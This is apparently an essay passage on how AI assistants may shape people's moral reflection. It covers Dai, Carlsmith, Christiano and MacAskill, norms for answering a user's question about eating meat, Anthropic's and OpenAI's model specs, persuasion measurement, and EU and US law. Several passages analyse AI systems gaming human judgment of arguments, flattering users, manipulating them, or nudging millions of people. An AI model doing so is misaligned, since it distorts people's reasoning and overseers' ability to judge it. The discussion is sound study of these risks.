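Suppose that in 2060 an AI adviser gives Doreen's niece a sound argument that the living owe something to the dead. If she has learned that only effects on living people count as moral reasons, she will think the argument starts from a mistake. More information won't help much, because she will use the same standard to decide which information matters.

Human standards also matter if AI does most of the philosophy. Wei Dai has pointed out that human judgment is currently the only way to measure progress on the deepest philosophical problems, and that it may be easier for AI systems to game that judgment than to make real progress. A system that people reward for convincing arguments will learn what convinces them. If assistants have already accustomed people to accepting whatever sounds reasonable, their judgment will be even easier to game.

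### The will to reflect

People also have to want to reflect. In the sycophancy experiment, talking with an agreeable assistant made participants surer that they were in the right, and someone who is sure has less reason to think again. Dai thought in 2018 that people who are certain of their values would have an advantage in a contest to spread values, because they could tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds. People who suspect they are wrong would give up the chance to learn if they did the same.

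People may reflect on a moral question and still not act on their conclusion. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) observes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He expects the same response if an AI told people that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency.

Losing the willingness to reflect may be the hardest damage to repair, because people who never reflect won't discover their mistakes. Those who do reflect can discover a mistaken judgment and, with more difficulty, a mistaken standard.

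### Would early damage wash out?

Dai has also asked whether human values lie in a broad basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same end, just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If the basin is broad, people whose values are somewhat damaged could still reach the same conclusions as everyone else through reflection.

Suppose a population would have rated the importance of promises to the dead at 60 out of 100, but assistants lowered the rating to 52. If each round of reflection moves the rating halfway to the same final value, wherever it started, the 8-point difference shrinks to 4, then 2, and is below a tenth of a point after seven rounds. But suppose reflection instead makes people's principles more consistent, so that a population starting above 55 ends near 90 and one starting below 55 ends near 10. Then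 the same 8 points would cause the population to end near 10 instead of 90, though a population lowered from 80 to 72 would still end near 90.

An early change in someone's views therefore matters most near a boundary between starting points that lead reflection to different conclusions. People may be near one on questions they have hardly considered, such as what they owe to digital minds, and the experiments suggest that advice moves people most when they are unsure. Even where a wide range of starting points leads to the same conclusion, this protects only against changes in the starting point. Changing people's standards can change the conclusion they reach, and weakening their will to reflect can stop them before they reach it.

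There is little evidence about how broad the basin is. The deliberative polls mentioned earlier brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, which suggests good conditions help people converge. But the students who discussed self-driving cars mostly kept their initial views. Both kinds of discussion were far too short to show what decades of reflection would do. Moral realism would make a broad basin more plausible, provided people can detect moral facts and the influence hasn't damaged that ability.

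One reason to expect path dependence is that an experience can change how a person judges that experience. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live. So whether she ends up an altruist or an egoist may depend on whether someone warned her about the book before she opened it.

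### Leaving the repair to later researchers

A commenter on Dai's 2018 post suggested that AI researchers could leave the problem of corrupted values for later, because they don't have to solve every problem at once if they improve safety methods in step with AI's abilities. Dai thought this made sense, but said researchers should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and will need solving.

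Postponing the repair of corrupted values is riskier than postponing work on a mathematical conjecture, because the corruption could affect the people who are supposed to repair it, and they might then see nothing to fix. But people in the future would also know much more about how persuasion works, and could have decades of data on how moral views changed. The case for leaving the work to them is strongest if the damage is patchy, so that some people can still recognise it in others.

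Another commenter suggested that an AI could answer to idealized versions of people, or to people in some safe environment, instead of people in the real world. Dai replied that even idealized people might not be entirely safe. Someone in the real world would also have to choose the idealization.

### Reconstructing views from older records

Later researchers might instead try to recover what people valued before assistants influenced them. They could train a model only on books, letters, surveys and forum posts from before late 2022. For individuals, Yudkowsky's method already includes looking back through the history of a person's mind. An AI might use Doreen's old letters to reconstruct how she thought about the promise while her brother was alive.

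Such a reconstruction could show what people used to think, but researchers would need to know what people would think by now if assistants had never existed. Without assistants, people in 2060 would still have lived through other technologies, elections, wars and arguments, and their views would have changed. The longer AI shapes work, schooling and friendship, the harder it becomes to imagine the same society without it. Someone born in 2030 has no views from before assistants to recover. Old records also contain little about new questions, including some of the most important ones. Researchers using a model of the public in 2021 could only guess what that public would have decided about the rights of digital minds.

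Restoring the old views could also do damage. If people in 2060 care more about animals than people did in 2021, assistants may have corrupted their views or taught them something, and researchers could not tell which from the records. Automatically reversing every change would undo any moral progress along with the harm.

Old records may be more useful for prompting questions than for supplying answers. Doreen's niece could learn from a model trained on them that many people once felt bound by promises to the dead, and could read their reasons in their own words. She could then decide whether her generation had refuted those reasons or just stopped hearing them. Nobody would need to work out what people would have valued without AI, but she would need to be curious enough to ask, and her standards would have to allow an unfamiliar reason to persuade her.

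### If there are no true values to recover

The word "repair" suggests that everyone has a correct set of values that good reflection would reveal. Carlsmith examines a popular version of this idea, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some ideal process, such as learning all the relevant facts.

The view works well for simple mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness in this way. Like Fred, he has a clear aim and is wrong about a fact.

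Most moral uncertainty is messier than this. An imaginary robot built to make paperclips might have its goal written down somewhere inside it, but people have conflicting attitudes, and different idealizing processes would make them coherent in different ways. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that anything determines whether this being has discovered something precious or has become alien to him.

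He also considers a criterion close to the reversal test, that a process is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. But people become attached to their home towns this way, and would have become attached to other towns if they had grown up there. He concludes that no hypothetical self can determine what a person should value unless she chooses to let it, and that people have to create themselves, often in the present.

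If Carlsmith is right, nobody can repair Doreen's values by finding the ones she was supposed to have. But the worry about assistants is also weaker, because there were no such values for them to move her away from. She can still be mistaken by her own standards, as Alfred is, and she still has to choose which influences to trust. In one respect, Carlsmith's view makes present influence more important, because that influence affects the person making the choice, and no wiser self has the authority to correct her later.

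### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes to protect reflection from competition, which he argues pushes people to adopt whatever ideologies spread best and to rely on whichever AI is available first. In his view, deliberation should instead lead people to views they really believe, and to trust an AI only when its judgment is better than theirs.

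He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but then they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one of them an advantage. He suggests they let AI systems compete for them instead. Alice's AI would earn money and keep her safe while she thought, and she would later tell it how to use what it had gained. If the AI protected her well enough, the competition would have little effect on her conclusions.

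Persuasion complicates this plan, because Alice needs to hear other people's arguments to deliberate well, but the same conversations give them a chance to manipulate her. Christiano therefore doesn't expect to separate deliberation from competition completely. Today's assistants are a clear example of this problem, because companies compete for users through the same conversations in which those users think about what is right.

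Dai raised a different objection, that competition may have kept people's thinking sound. He thought the European Enlightenment's standards of reasoning spread largely because societies conquered others or had to keep up with them. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random, like fashions in clothing. Christiano agreed that competition is an important check, but saw little evidence of permanent decline.

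Dai and Christiano also guessed how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it was probably more than half. Christiano guessed 10 percent from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from harder ones. Neither had data for these guesses, but even on Christiano's figures the problem is large. He thought it was about as important as AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) but received ten to a hundred times less investment.

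Separating deliberation from competition in the future would protect whatever values people had by then, including the ones they got from assistants, but it would not undo earlier changes. Dai similarly said that people might never recover from drift that happens before the separation. Christiano's view implies that the problem is urgent in fewer cases. He thinks the main danger behind his first 10 percent is that people will lock in a poor view, so present influence would matter most where someone could soon make its effects permanent.

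### How much a delay would help

In a later exchange, Dai and MacAskill disagreed about how much time humanity needs. Dai wrote that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well. He judged from related fields that this could take decades, so he thought it might not be possible without pausing AI development for that long.

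MacAskill also favours slowing down, but thinks the first few months matter most. He argued that the value of extra time grows no faster than the logarithm of the time available. If it grows logarithmically, extending a period of explosive AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Dai replied that people may have to solve several problems, all of them correctly, to get a very good future. He illustrated this with the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), which he compared with its fourth power. If x is the length of a pause in years and f is the chance of solving one problem, the fourth power is the chance of solving four independent ones:

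| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 6 months | 52% | 7% |
| 1 year | 53% | 8% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |

With four problems, the second decade helps slightly more than the first. But much of the disagreement with MacAskill comes from the curve for a single problem, where going from six months to a year adds less than 2 percentage points and going from ten years to twenty adds about 12. He would expect the earlier doubling to add more, because he thinks the value of extra time probably grows even more slowly than the logarithm. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth.

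Dai gave two more reasons why long pauses might be disproportionately valuable. People might learn to enhance human intelligence during the pause, which would speed up the remaining work. Humanity might also come to understand the risks well enough to make good decisions about AI from then on.

If MacAskill is right, modest steps taken soon could achieve much of the possible benefit. He suggested training AI to work on these problems months earlier than companies otherwise would, and stopping people from developing extremely partisan AI advisers that reinforce their users' worldviews. If Dai is right, though, a reliable defence may not arrive in time, so avoiding corruption now would spare people from having to find a way to repair it. Dai also worried that people who built careers on solving these problems would become too confident in their solutions, which would make it harder to agree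 on a pause.

### Handing moral decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog would rather have AI make most of the important decisions. He argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. He envisions systems that study moral questions and change their minds in response to good arguments. He thinks it would be a disaster for them to lock in today's human values, just as it would have been to lock in those of any past society.

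He thinks the hand-off should wait for strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, are excellent at philosophy, and have values that are stable but open to revision. They should also have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. If the hand-off happens early, people should ideally have a legal way to reverse it.

He responds to the suggestion that people should keep a veto by arguing that letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve them. The comparison works for questions with a clear measure of success, as in chess, but in ethics what counts as success is part of what people dispute.

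Under this plan, how much early influence on people matters depends partly on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral facts and AI can find them, the answer wouldn't depend on how assistants had changed people's opinions. If there are none, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to seek a compromise among the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. He imagines a parliament where each theory gets seats in proportion to how many people would end up holding it. AI would then need to extrapolate people's views, and the problems with starting points and idealization would return.

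People would also decide when the systems were ready. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, and building tests of philosophical skill. But philosophers use assistants too, and if their sense of a good argument came partly from AI, they might give high marks to systems that argue in the same style. He also suggests that governments require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan, to stop any one company from promoting its own values. This would help protect against a power grab, but would offer less protection against errors the models share.

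Under his proposal, it would therefore matter less if an ordinary user picked up a poor view about promises, provided that AI could later find the truth without her. The values developers give their models now would matter more, as would whether the people who will judge those models can still recognise good moral reasoning.

### How long repair would take

Torges's distinction between learning facts and changing one's values suggests that people could quickly find out that assistants had influenced them, but might take much longer to change their values in response.

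Torges considers whether AI could shorten this second process by simulating a wiser version of someone and reporting what that version wants. Like Carlsmith, he thinks no single procedure is the right one, so different simulations might give different answers. And hearing the answer would not make the person want it. Predicting the person's choice wouldn't help either. If an AI tells Doreen that after years of thought she will decide to honour her promise, the prediction may describe what she would have done anyway, or it may cause her to do it, in which case the AI has made the decision for her.

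Torges thinks AI can still help people change, as a mentor, coach, friend or artist can. People would have to learn to tell whether such an influence was helping or undermining them. Assistants already play some of these roles for their users, so on his view part of the process meant for the long reflection may have begun without the safeguards its advocates had in mind.

Values that take years to change may withstand a few weeks of one-sided drafts, and a long reflection would give people more chances to notice their mistakes. But slow change becomes a serious problem if the big decisions come quickly. Someone who has relied on an assistant's moral judgment since childhood might need years of practice to develop her own. If a vote on how to use very advanced AI came only a few months after its arrival, she wouldn't have enough time.

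## Norms proposed to protect moral reflection

People may not have time to repair their values later, so it is worth trying to limit the damage now. Some proposed norms concern how an assistant should answer a moral question, while others concern what companies should measure and what governments should forbid.

Joel is nineteen, has eaten meat all his life, mostly chicken, and asks an assistant whether it is wrong to eat meat. His answer would depend on which norm the assistant followed:

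| Norm | What Joel would get |
|---|---|
| Decline to give a view | The assistant tells him this is a personal decision and offers to help with whatever diet he chooses. |
| Present several views fairly | It sets out the argument from animal suffering, the case for eating animals that lived well, the view that animals have no rights, and what some religions teach. |
| Give a view with its reasons | It tells him that buying factory-farmed chicken is probably wrong, because the birds suffer a lot for a small benefit to him, and adds that many thoughtful people disagree. |
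| Draw out his own reasons first | It asks what made him wonder, and whether he would mind if farms treated dogs the way they treat chickens. |
| Raise affected interests | It describes what his choice means for the chickens, slaughterhouse workers, the climate and his family's meals, and leaves the conclusion to him. |

### Declining to answer

Declining protects Joel from adopting a verdict just because an assistant gave it, and it stops one company's verdict from reaching everyone who asks. But it also favours existing habits, because with nothing new to think about, Joel and most other people who ask will probably go on eating what they always have. Calling the matter a personal decision favours those habits further, because people who think eating meat is wrong don't regard it as merely personal, any more than they would beating a dog.

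An assistant can't decline every moral question either. Having no view on beating dogs would be absurd, so its developers have to sort questions into settled and open ones. An assistant built on this norm in 1750 might have declined to say whether slavery was wrong, since many educated people defended it. OpenAI rejected the norm in February 2025. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the company as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

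Declining to give a verdict is easier to defend when an assistant's verdicts are unreliable. In close cases from Reddit, rewording the question often reversed the answer. If the same would happen with Joel's question, he loses little by not hearing the verdict, though he also misses the reasons the assistant would have given.

### Several views, or one

Presenting several views makes Joel more likely to meet a consideration that he and his friends have never thought of, and gives him no single verdict to defer to. But it is difficult to choose the views and decide how much space each one gets. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, about 48 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat is ordinarily permissible, and about 45 percent favoured vegetarianism or veganism. In a 2023 Gallup poll, about 5 percent of Americans described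 themselves as vegetarian or vegan, though people's diets don't always match their beliefs. An assistant that followed the philosophers would give each side roughly equal space, while one that followed the public's habits would barely mention the case against meat.

Fair presentation can also make weak arguments look as good as strong ones. If one of the views depends on the claim that chickens feel no pain, an assistant that lists that view without comment misleads Joel. After reading four balanced views, Joel may also keep eating chicken while he thinks about the question, as he would have if the assistant had declined to answer.

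An assistant that gives its view avoids false balance and makes its influence visible. If it has a leaning, Joel is better off knowing the leaning and the reasons for it, because he can then argue with them. A friend whose judgment he respected would probably share their view too, but a friend doesn't give the same answer to millions of people. If 10 million people asked and the answer changed the minds of 3 percent, 300,000 people would move in the same direction for the same reasons, and any flaw in those reasons would mislead them all.

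Adding that others disagree may not help much. Bare recommendations swayed people in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, and warnings did not reduce the effect of biased writing suggestions. The assistant's view may also reflect nothing more than the tastes of the people who rated the model's answers. This norm works best for the parts of the question that have a clear answer. An assistant can tell Joel plainly how farms keep chickens and what biologists know about the birds' capacity for pain, and withhold its verdict until he asks for it.

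### Starting from the user, or from those affected

Asking for Joel's reasons first gives him practice in moral reasoning, which the other norms may not, and something to compare with the assistant's reasons. The support for this norm is still mostly theoretical. Joel may also have few reasons to give. If he knows nothing about farming, he may say only that everyone eats meat and that it tastes good, and then feel he has to defend those reasons. The question about dogs also steers him, just as asking whether a lion does wrong by eating a zebra would steer him the other way. Some users just want an answer and may switch to another assistant if they keep getting questions.

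The chickens arguably have more at stake than Joel does. By raising the interests of everyone affected, the assistant addresses blind spots that nearly everybody shares and that a person may never discover by reasoning well from familiar considerations. The assistant doesn't need a moral theory to do this, since it can describe the life of a chicken on a factory farm without telling Joel whether to maximise well-being or respect rights.

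However, someone has to decide whose interests to mention. If chickens count, then shrimp might too, and so might the insects that farmers kill to protect crops. A Catholic could ask why an assistant that brings up chickens says nothing about embryos when a couple asks about fertility treatment. Mentioning both or neither would be more consistent than mentioning only one. Even talking about interests favours some moral outlooks over others. For example, if a Jew avoids pork because of a commandment, a list of who benefits and who is harmed would leave out that reason.

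How often the assistant raises these interests also matters. Joel asked about meat, so the chickens' interests are relevant. But if the assistant mentioned them every time he asked for a recipe, he would learn to skip that part of the answer.

A company can apply different norms in different conversations. A good answer to Joel might start with the facts about chicken farming, set out the main considerations, including those about the birds, and ask which matter to him. It would give a verdict only if he wanted one. The answer would still influence him, but he could see most of the ways it did.

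### Who decides which views are reasonable

No answer is neutral in its effects, because every answer, including silence, makes some conclusions more likely than others. An assistant can still be fair to people who disagree. To test this, researchers could ask a cattle farmer and a vegan whether its answer states each of their positions as well as they could. But someone has to choose whom to ask. Few people would include someone who thinks cruelty to animals is good in itself, and that seems right. Confident judgments about whom to exclude can still be wrong, however. A slave trader in 1750 might have been just as sure that nobody needed to consult the people he sold.

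Companies currently make most of these choices, sometimes with advice. OpenAI showed members of the public prompts for which the ideal answer may be subjective, and asked them to rank four candidate answers to each and explain their rankings. The company then compared their reasoning with its own principles. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, so they could point out something all four answers had missed. But OpenAI selected the prompts, so it decided which questions they considered.

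The people who make these choices have begun to attract political attention. In October 2026, the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, published *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), a profile of the ethicists who shape Claude's character. A belief in objective morality would not obviously make someone a safer choice for that job, because it might make them more willing to have Claude teach moral facts as they see them.

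### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data.

In the constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on every side of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If asked for its opinion, it may decline to give one while admitting that it has one. This reticence applies to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic warns that it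 does not excuse false balance. Joel would probably get several views and plain statements of fact, but Claude would still have to judge whether his question is contested in this sense.

Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of promoting its own views. It suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This check for manipulation is close to the endorsement test, and it could catch an assistant that knowingly played on Joel's guilt. It would not have helped Doreen, because an assistant can disclose only the tendencies it has noticed, and nobody had noticed that her brother kept coming last in her drafts.

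Anthropic points out that Claude talks with an enormous number of people, and that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. The copies therefore tend to make the same choices, and their mistakes compound. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a related passage in which Anthropic argues that Claude's influence on society makes honesty even more important for Claude than for a person. Anthropic recognises the problem of shared errors, but most of its guidance concerns what Claude should do within a conversation, and Claude cannot see from one conversation how its answers affect millions of other people.

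OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the new spec, GPT should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not adopt a perspective just to please the user. If GPT follows this rule, Joel and a committed vegan who ask the same question should get much the same considerations.

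OpenAI also addresses what people would want on reflection, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI rejects both a model that aims for immediate approval and one that privately decides what someone really wants. GPT can point out a consequence the user has overlooked, or help them think again before sending an angry email. But it should not treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made, which in effect rules out a small, everyday version of extrapolated volition. Suppose GPT predicted that Joel would give up meat after a year's thought. It could tell him which considerations might change his mind, but it should not start leaving chicken off his shopping list.

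OpenAI's reason is partly that it does not want to be the moral judge. In a March 2026 explanation, it described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." But OpenAI cannot avoid moral judgments entirely. An earlier version of its *Model Spec*, from October 2025, told the model to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Most people would welcome that rule, but it is a moral judgment, and it leaves the treatment of chickens as an open question.

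Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec resembles the old one in substance. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That matters for moral questions, because telling GPT to be both objective and supportive of human agency doesn't settle most of the difficult choices.

Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Publishing the documents still helps outsiders tell which behaviour a company intended. If GPT regularly argued Joel out of eating meat when he had asked only a neutral question, OpenAI could not defend this as its policy.

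### Giving assistants concern for others

In Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI systems should have prosocial drives, which are dispositions to consider the interests of wider society without being told to. They expect these drives to matter more as AI systems come to advise on political strategy, run research organisations and design institutions. They hope that, among other benefits, the drives will improve reasoning across society. They don't think the outcome is fixed, because developers and customers could come to see AI either as a good citizen or as something that only carries out the user's will.

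In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a spectrum from AI that does whatever its owner wants, like a hammer, to AI with goals entirely its own. He favours something in between, with a broad and uncontroversial idea of what a good outcome is. A wholly obedient assistant might respond to an ethical dilemma by working out what the user most wants at that moment, whereas the kind he prefers would help the user reflect on their values. He thinks it would be a mistake, at least for now, for an assistant to announce that Kantianism is true. On this view, Joel's assistant could mention the chickens and encourage him to think about them, but should not try to convert him.

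The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said many people would find this creepy. They might not mind an assistant that tried to improve them according to values they shared, but they would mind one whose makers had a very different philosophy. Customers who don't want such drives could also complain that a company was imposing its values on them.

Wiblin then raised the argument that AI should have no agenda at all, because an AI with no vision of the good has no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument and added that if developers gave an AI no goals of its own, any attempt by it to manipulate people would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong. If the AI had prosocial drives, a developer who found it nudging thousands of users away from meat would have to work out whether this came from a fault or from those drives.

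He also gave reasons to doubt that an AI without goals would be safer. Models learn from text written by people with goals, so a model without goals might acquire some unpredictably. A model that learns to obey every order might also take on other traits of people who do that, whom he compared to psychopaths. He considers the question empirical.

Commercial pressure could make the debate over what character assistants should have irrelevant, if customers' tastes end up deciding it. Users can also override an assistant's character by changing its instructions. For example, a user who doesn't want to hear about chickens can tell the assistant to stop mentioning them.

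MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures leave companies some room to choose. The public cares intensely about a few kinds of AI behaviour but hardly cares about others, such as what assistants say about the nature of morality. There may be only a few leading companies, which copy one another, or just one for a time. If AI progress is very fast, the market may not have time to eliminate choices that reduce profits slightly.

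They also argue that early choices about how assistants behave could last. People used to assistants with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something cruel, while people used to pure tools may expect help with anything legal. Either expectation could sustain itself, because companies would build what the public expected and each generation of AI would help develop the next.

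Their reply is most convincing for situations that rarely arise, such as an AI's behaviour during a coup, because customers have little chance to reward or punish it. Moral conversations are common, though, and in the sycophancy experiment people preferred the assistant that agreed with them, so the market probably does exert pressure here. Companies could measure how much by adding a sentence about overlooked interests to a random selection of relevant answers and checking whether those users came back less often. If the difference were small, competition would be a weak reason to leave the sentence out.

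Companies could also agree on a norm so that none of them lost customers by following it. MacAskill and Davidson suggest a similar approach, which they call compromise alignment, to prevent conflict over whose side powerful AI is on. Developers would work out in advance which AI behaviour a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept, ideally in a way that others could verify. Applied to moral advice, such an agreement could discourage flattery, but it would also make assistants more alike. It would also mainly reflect the views of those with the power to object. For example, the meat industry might get a say in how assistants answered Joel, while chickens and future generations would have none.

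### Measuring influence

Rules about individual answers can't reveal whether a model is nudging millions of people slightly in the same direction. Companies could test whether a model persuades equally well in opposite directions, and publish the results. For example, researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. The model would argue to the first group that eating meat is wrong, argue to the second that it is fine, and discuss travel with the third. Everyone would then rate how wrong eating meat is on a 100-point scale. If the groups averaged 48, 37 and 40 respectively, the model would have moved people 8 points toward thinking it wrong and 3 points toward thinking it fine, an imbalance of 5 points.

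The imbalance could mean that training had made the model a better advocate for one side, or that this side had better arguments. A model should be more persuasive when it argues for the stronger case, such as for a round earth over a flat one. To investigate, researchers could give other participants the best cases that human advocates can write for each side. If those were equally persuasive, the model would be the more likely cause. But a model could pass the test by being equally manipulative in both directions. The test also doesn't show which way the model leans when nobody has told it to argue for a side, so researchers would need a fourth group who just asked it Joel's question.

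These tests would have to be large to detect small imbalances. If the standard deviation of people's changes is 10 points, researchers need about 4,700 people in each of the three original groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting an imbalance of 1 point, but only about 300 per group for an imbalance of 4 points. Few academic teams could recruit 14,000 people for a single moral question, but companies with hundreds of millions of users could, with those users' consent.

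Tests of single conversations can't show what happens over years. For that, researchers would need to repeatedly survey the same panel of people about their moral views and their reasons for them. A good comparison group would be hard to find, because people who avoid assistants probably differ from heavy users in other ways, such as age and attitude to technology. Researchers could instead pay a randomly chosen half of the panel to use assistants less.

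Suppose the group paid to use assistants less averaged two hours a week and the others five, and their ratings ended up 0.6 points apart. Each weekly hour of use would then account for about 0.2 points, provided the payment affected people's views only by reducing their use. This design would miss some influence, because people who rarely use assistants still talk to people who use them a lot. Panels would also have to start soon, since researchers can't collect people's current views after those views have changed.

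MacAskill and Davidson think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. Counting companies isn't enough to measure this variety, since different companies' models seem to share many errors. A research group could put Joel's question to every leading assistant and list the considerations that none of them raised. Governments could buy from several developers, and charities could pay for assistants that draw on different moral traditions. But variety does little good if people choose an assistant that already agrees with them. A vegan and a cattle farmer who did this might use very different assistants, but neither would hear the other side.

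Archives of earlier human writing could help later generations notice which reasons had dropped out of discussion. Books and public websites overrepresent people who published, so archivists who wanted to record how people thought about meat before AI assistants would also need sermons, farm diaries, family letters and interviews in many languages. Collecting these would raise questions of consent. Archivists would also have to record dates and origins carefully, because it is hard to show that a person wrote a recent text without an assistant's help.

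Old models are also worth keeping. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so researchers might one day be able to ask an old Claude model about eating meat. To reproduce what it told someone like Joel, they would also need its instructions and whatever it remembered about him.

### What the law covers

Current law reaches very little of this influence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but only when all of these conditions hold:

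1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group of people, or is reasonably likely to.

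A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only when a system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine for violating either ban is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The manipulation ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company could break it without trying to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. But the ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they are purposeful, and it is unclear whether techniques a model learned in training, without anyone choosing them, meet that condition.

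Doreen's case almost certainly falls outside the ban. She could see the order of her drafts, nobody had chosen that order to influence her, and selling the boat probably did her no significant harm. The ban would not protect Joel's chickens, because it covers only harm to people. It also doesn't cover a change in someone's beliefs that leads to no decision. A slight shift in the moral views of millions might make later reflection worse without harming any of them enough for the ban to apply.

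The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer, because they require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, written to help developers comply, includes harmful manipulation among those risks. The code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, including in large populations. An unplanned drift in moral views does not seem to fit that description, but developers who already test how persuasive their models are could measure unplanned influence in the same studies.

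The US federal rule that deals most directly with ideological neutrality is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompted them or can readily see them.

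The restriction on developers applies only to what they do intentionally, so a leaning that came from raters' tastes would not obviously violate it. The order could still affect the public indirectly if companies sell agencies the same models that everyone else uses. The order also shows how hard neutrality is to define. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and people who regard those ideas as basic fairness would say the government had taken a side.

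A law that prescribed how assistants should discuss meat would let whoever held power decide how they discuss it. It would be safer to require large developers to publish persuasion tests and give independent researchers access to their models, because this could reveal a model's leanings without dictating the correct view. Officials would still have to choose which questions to test, and they might not think to include those nearly everyone gets wrong.
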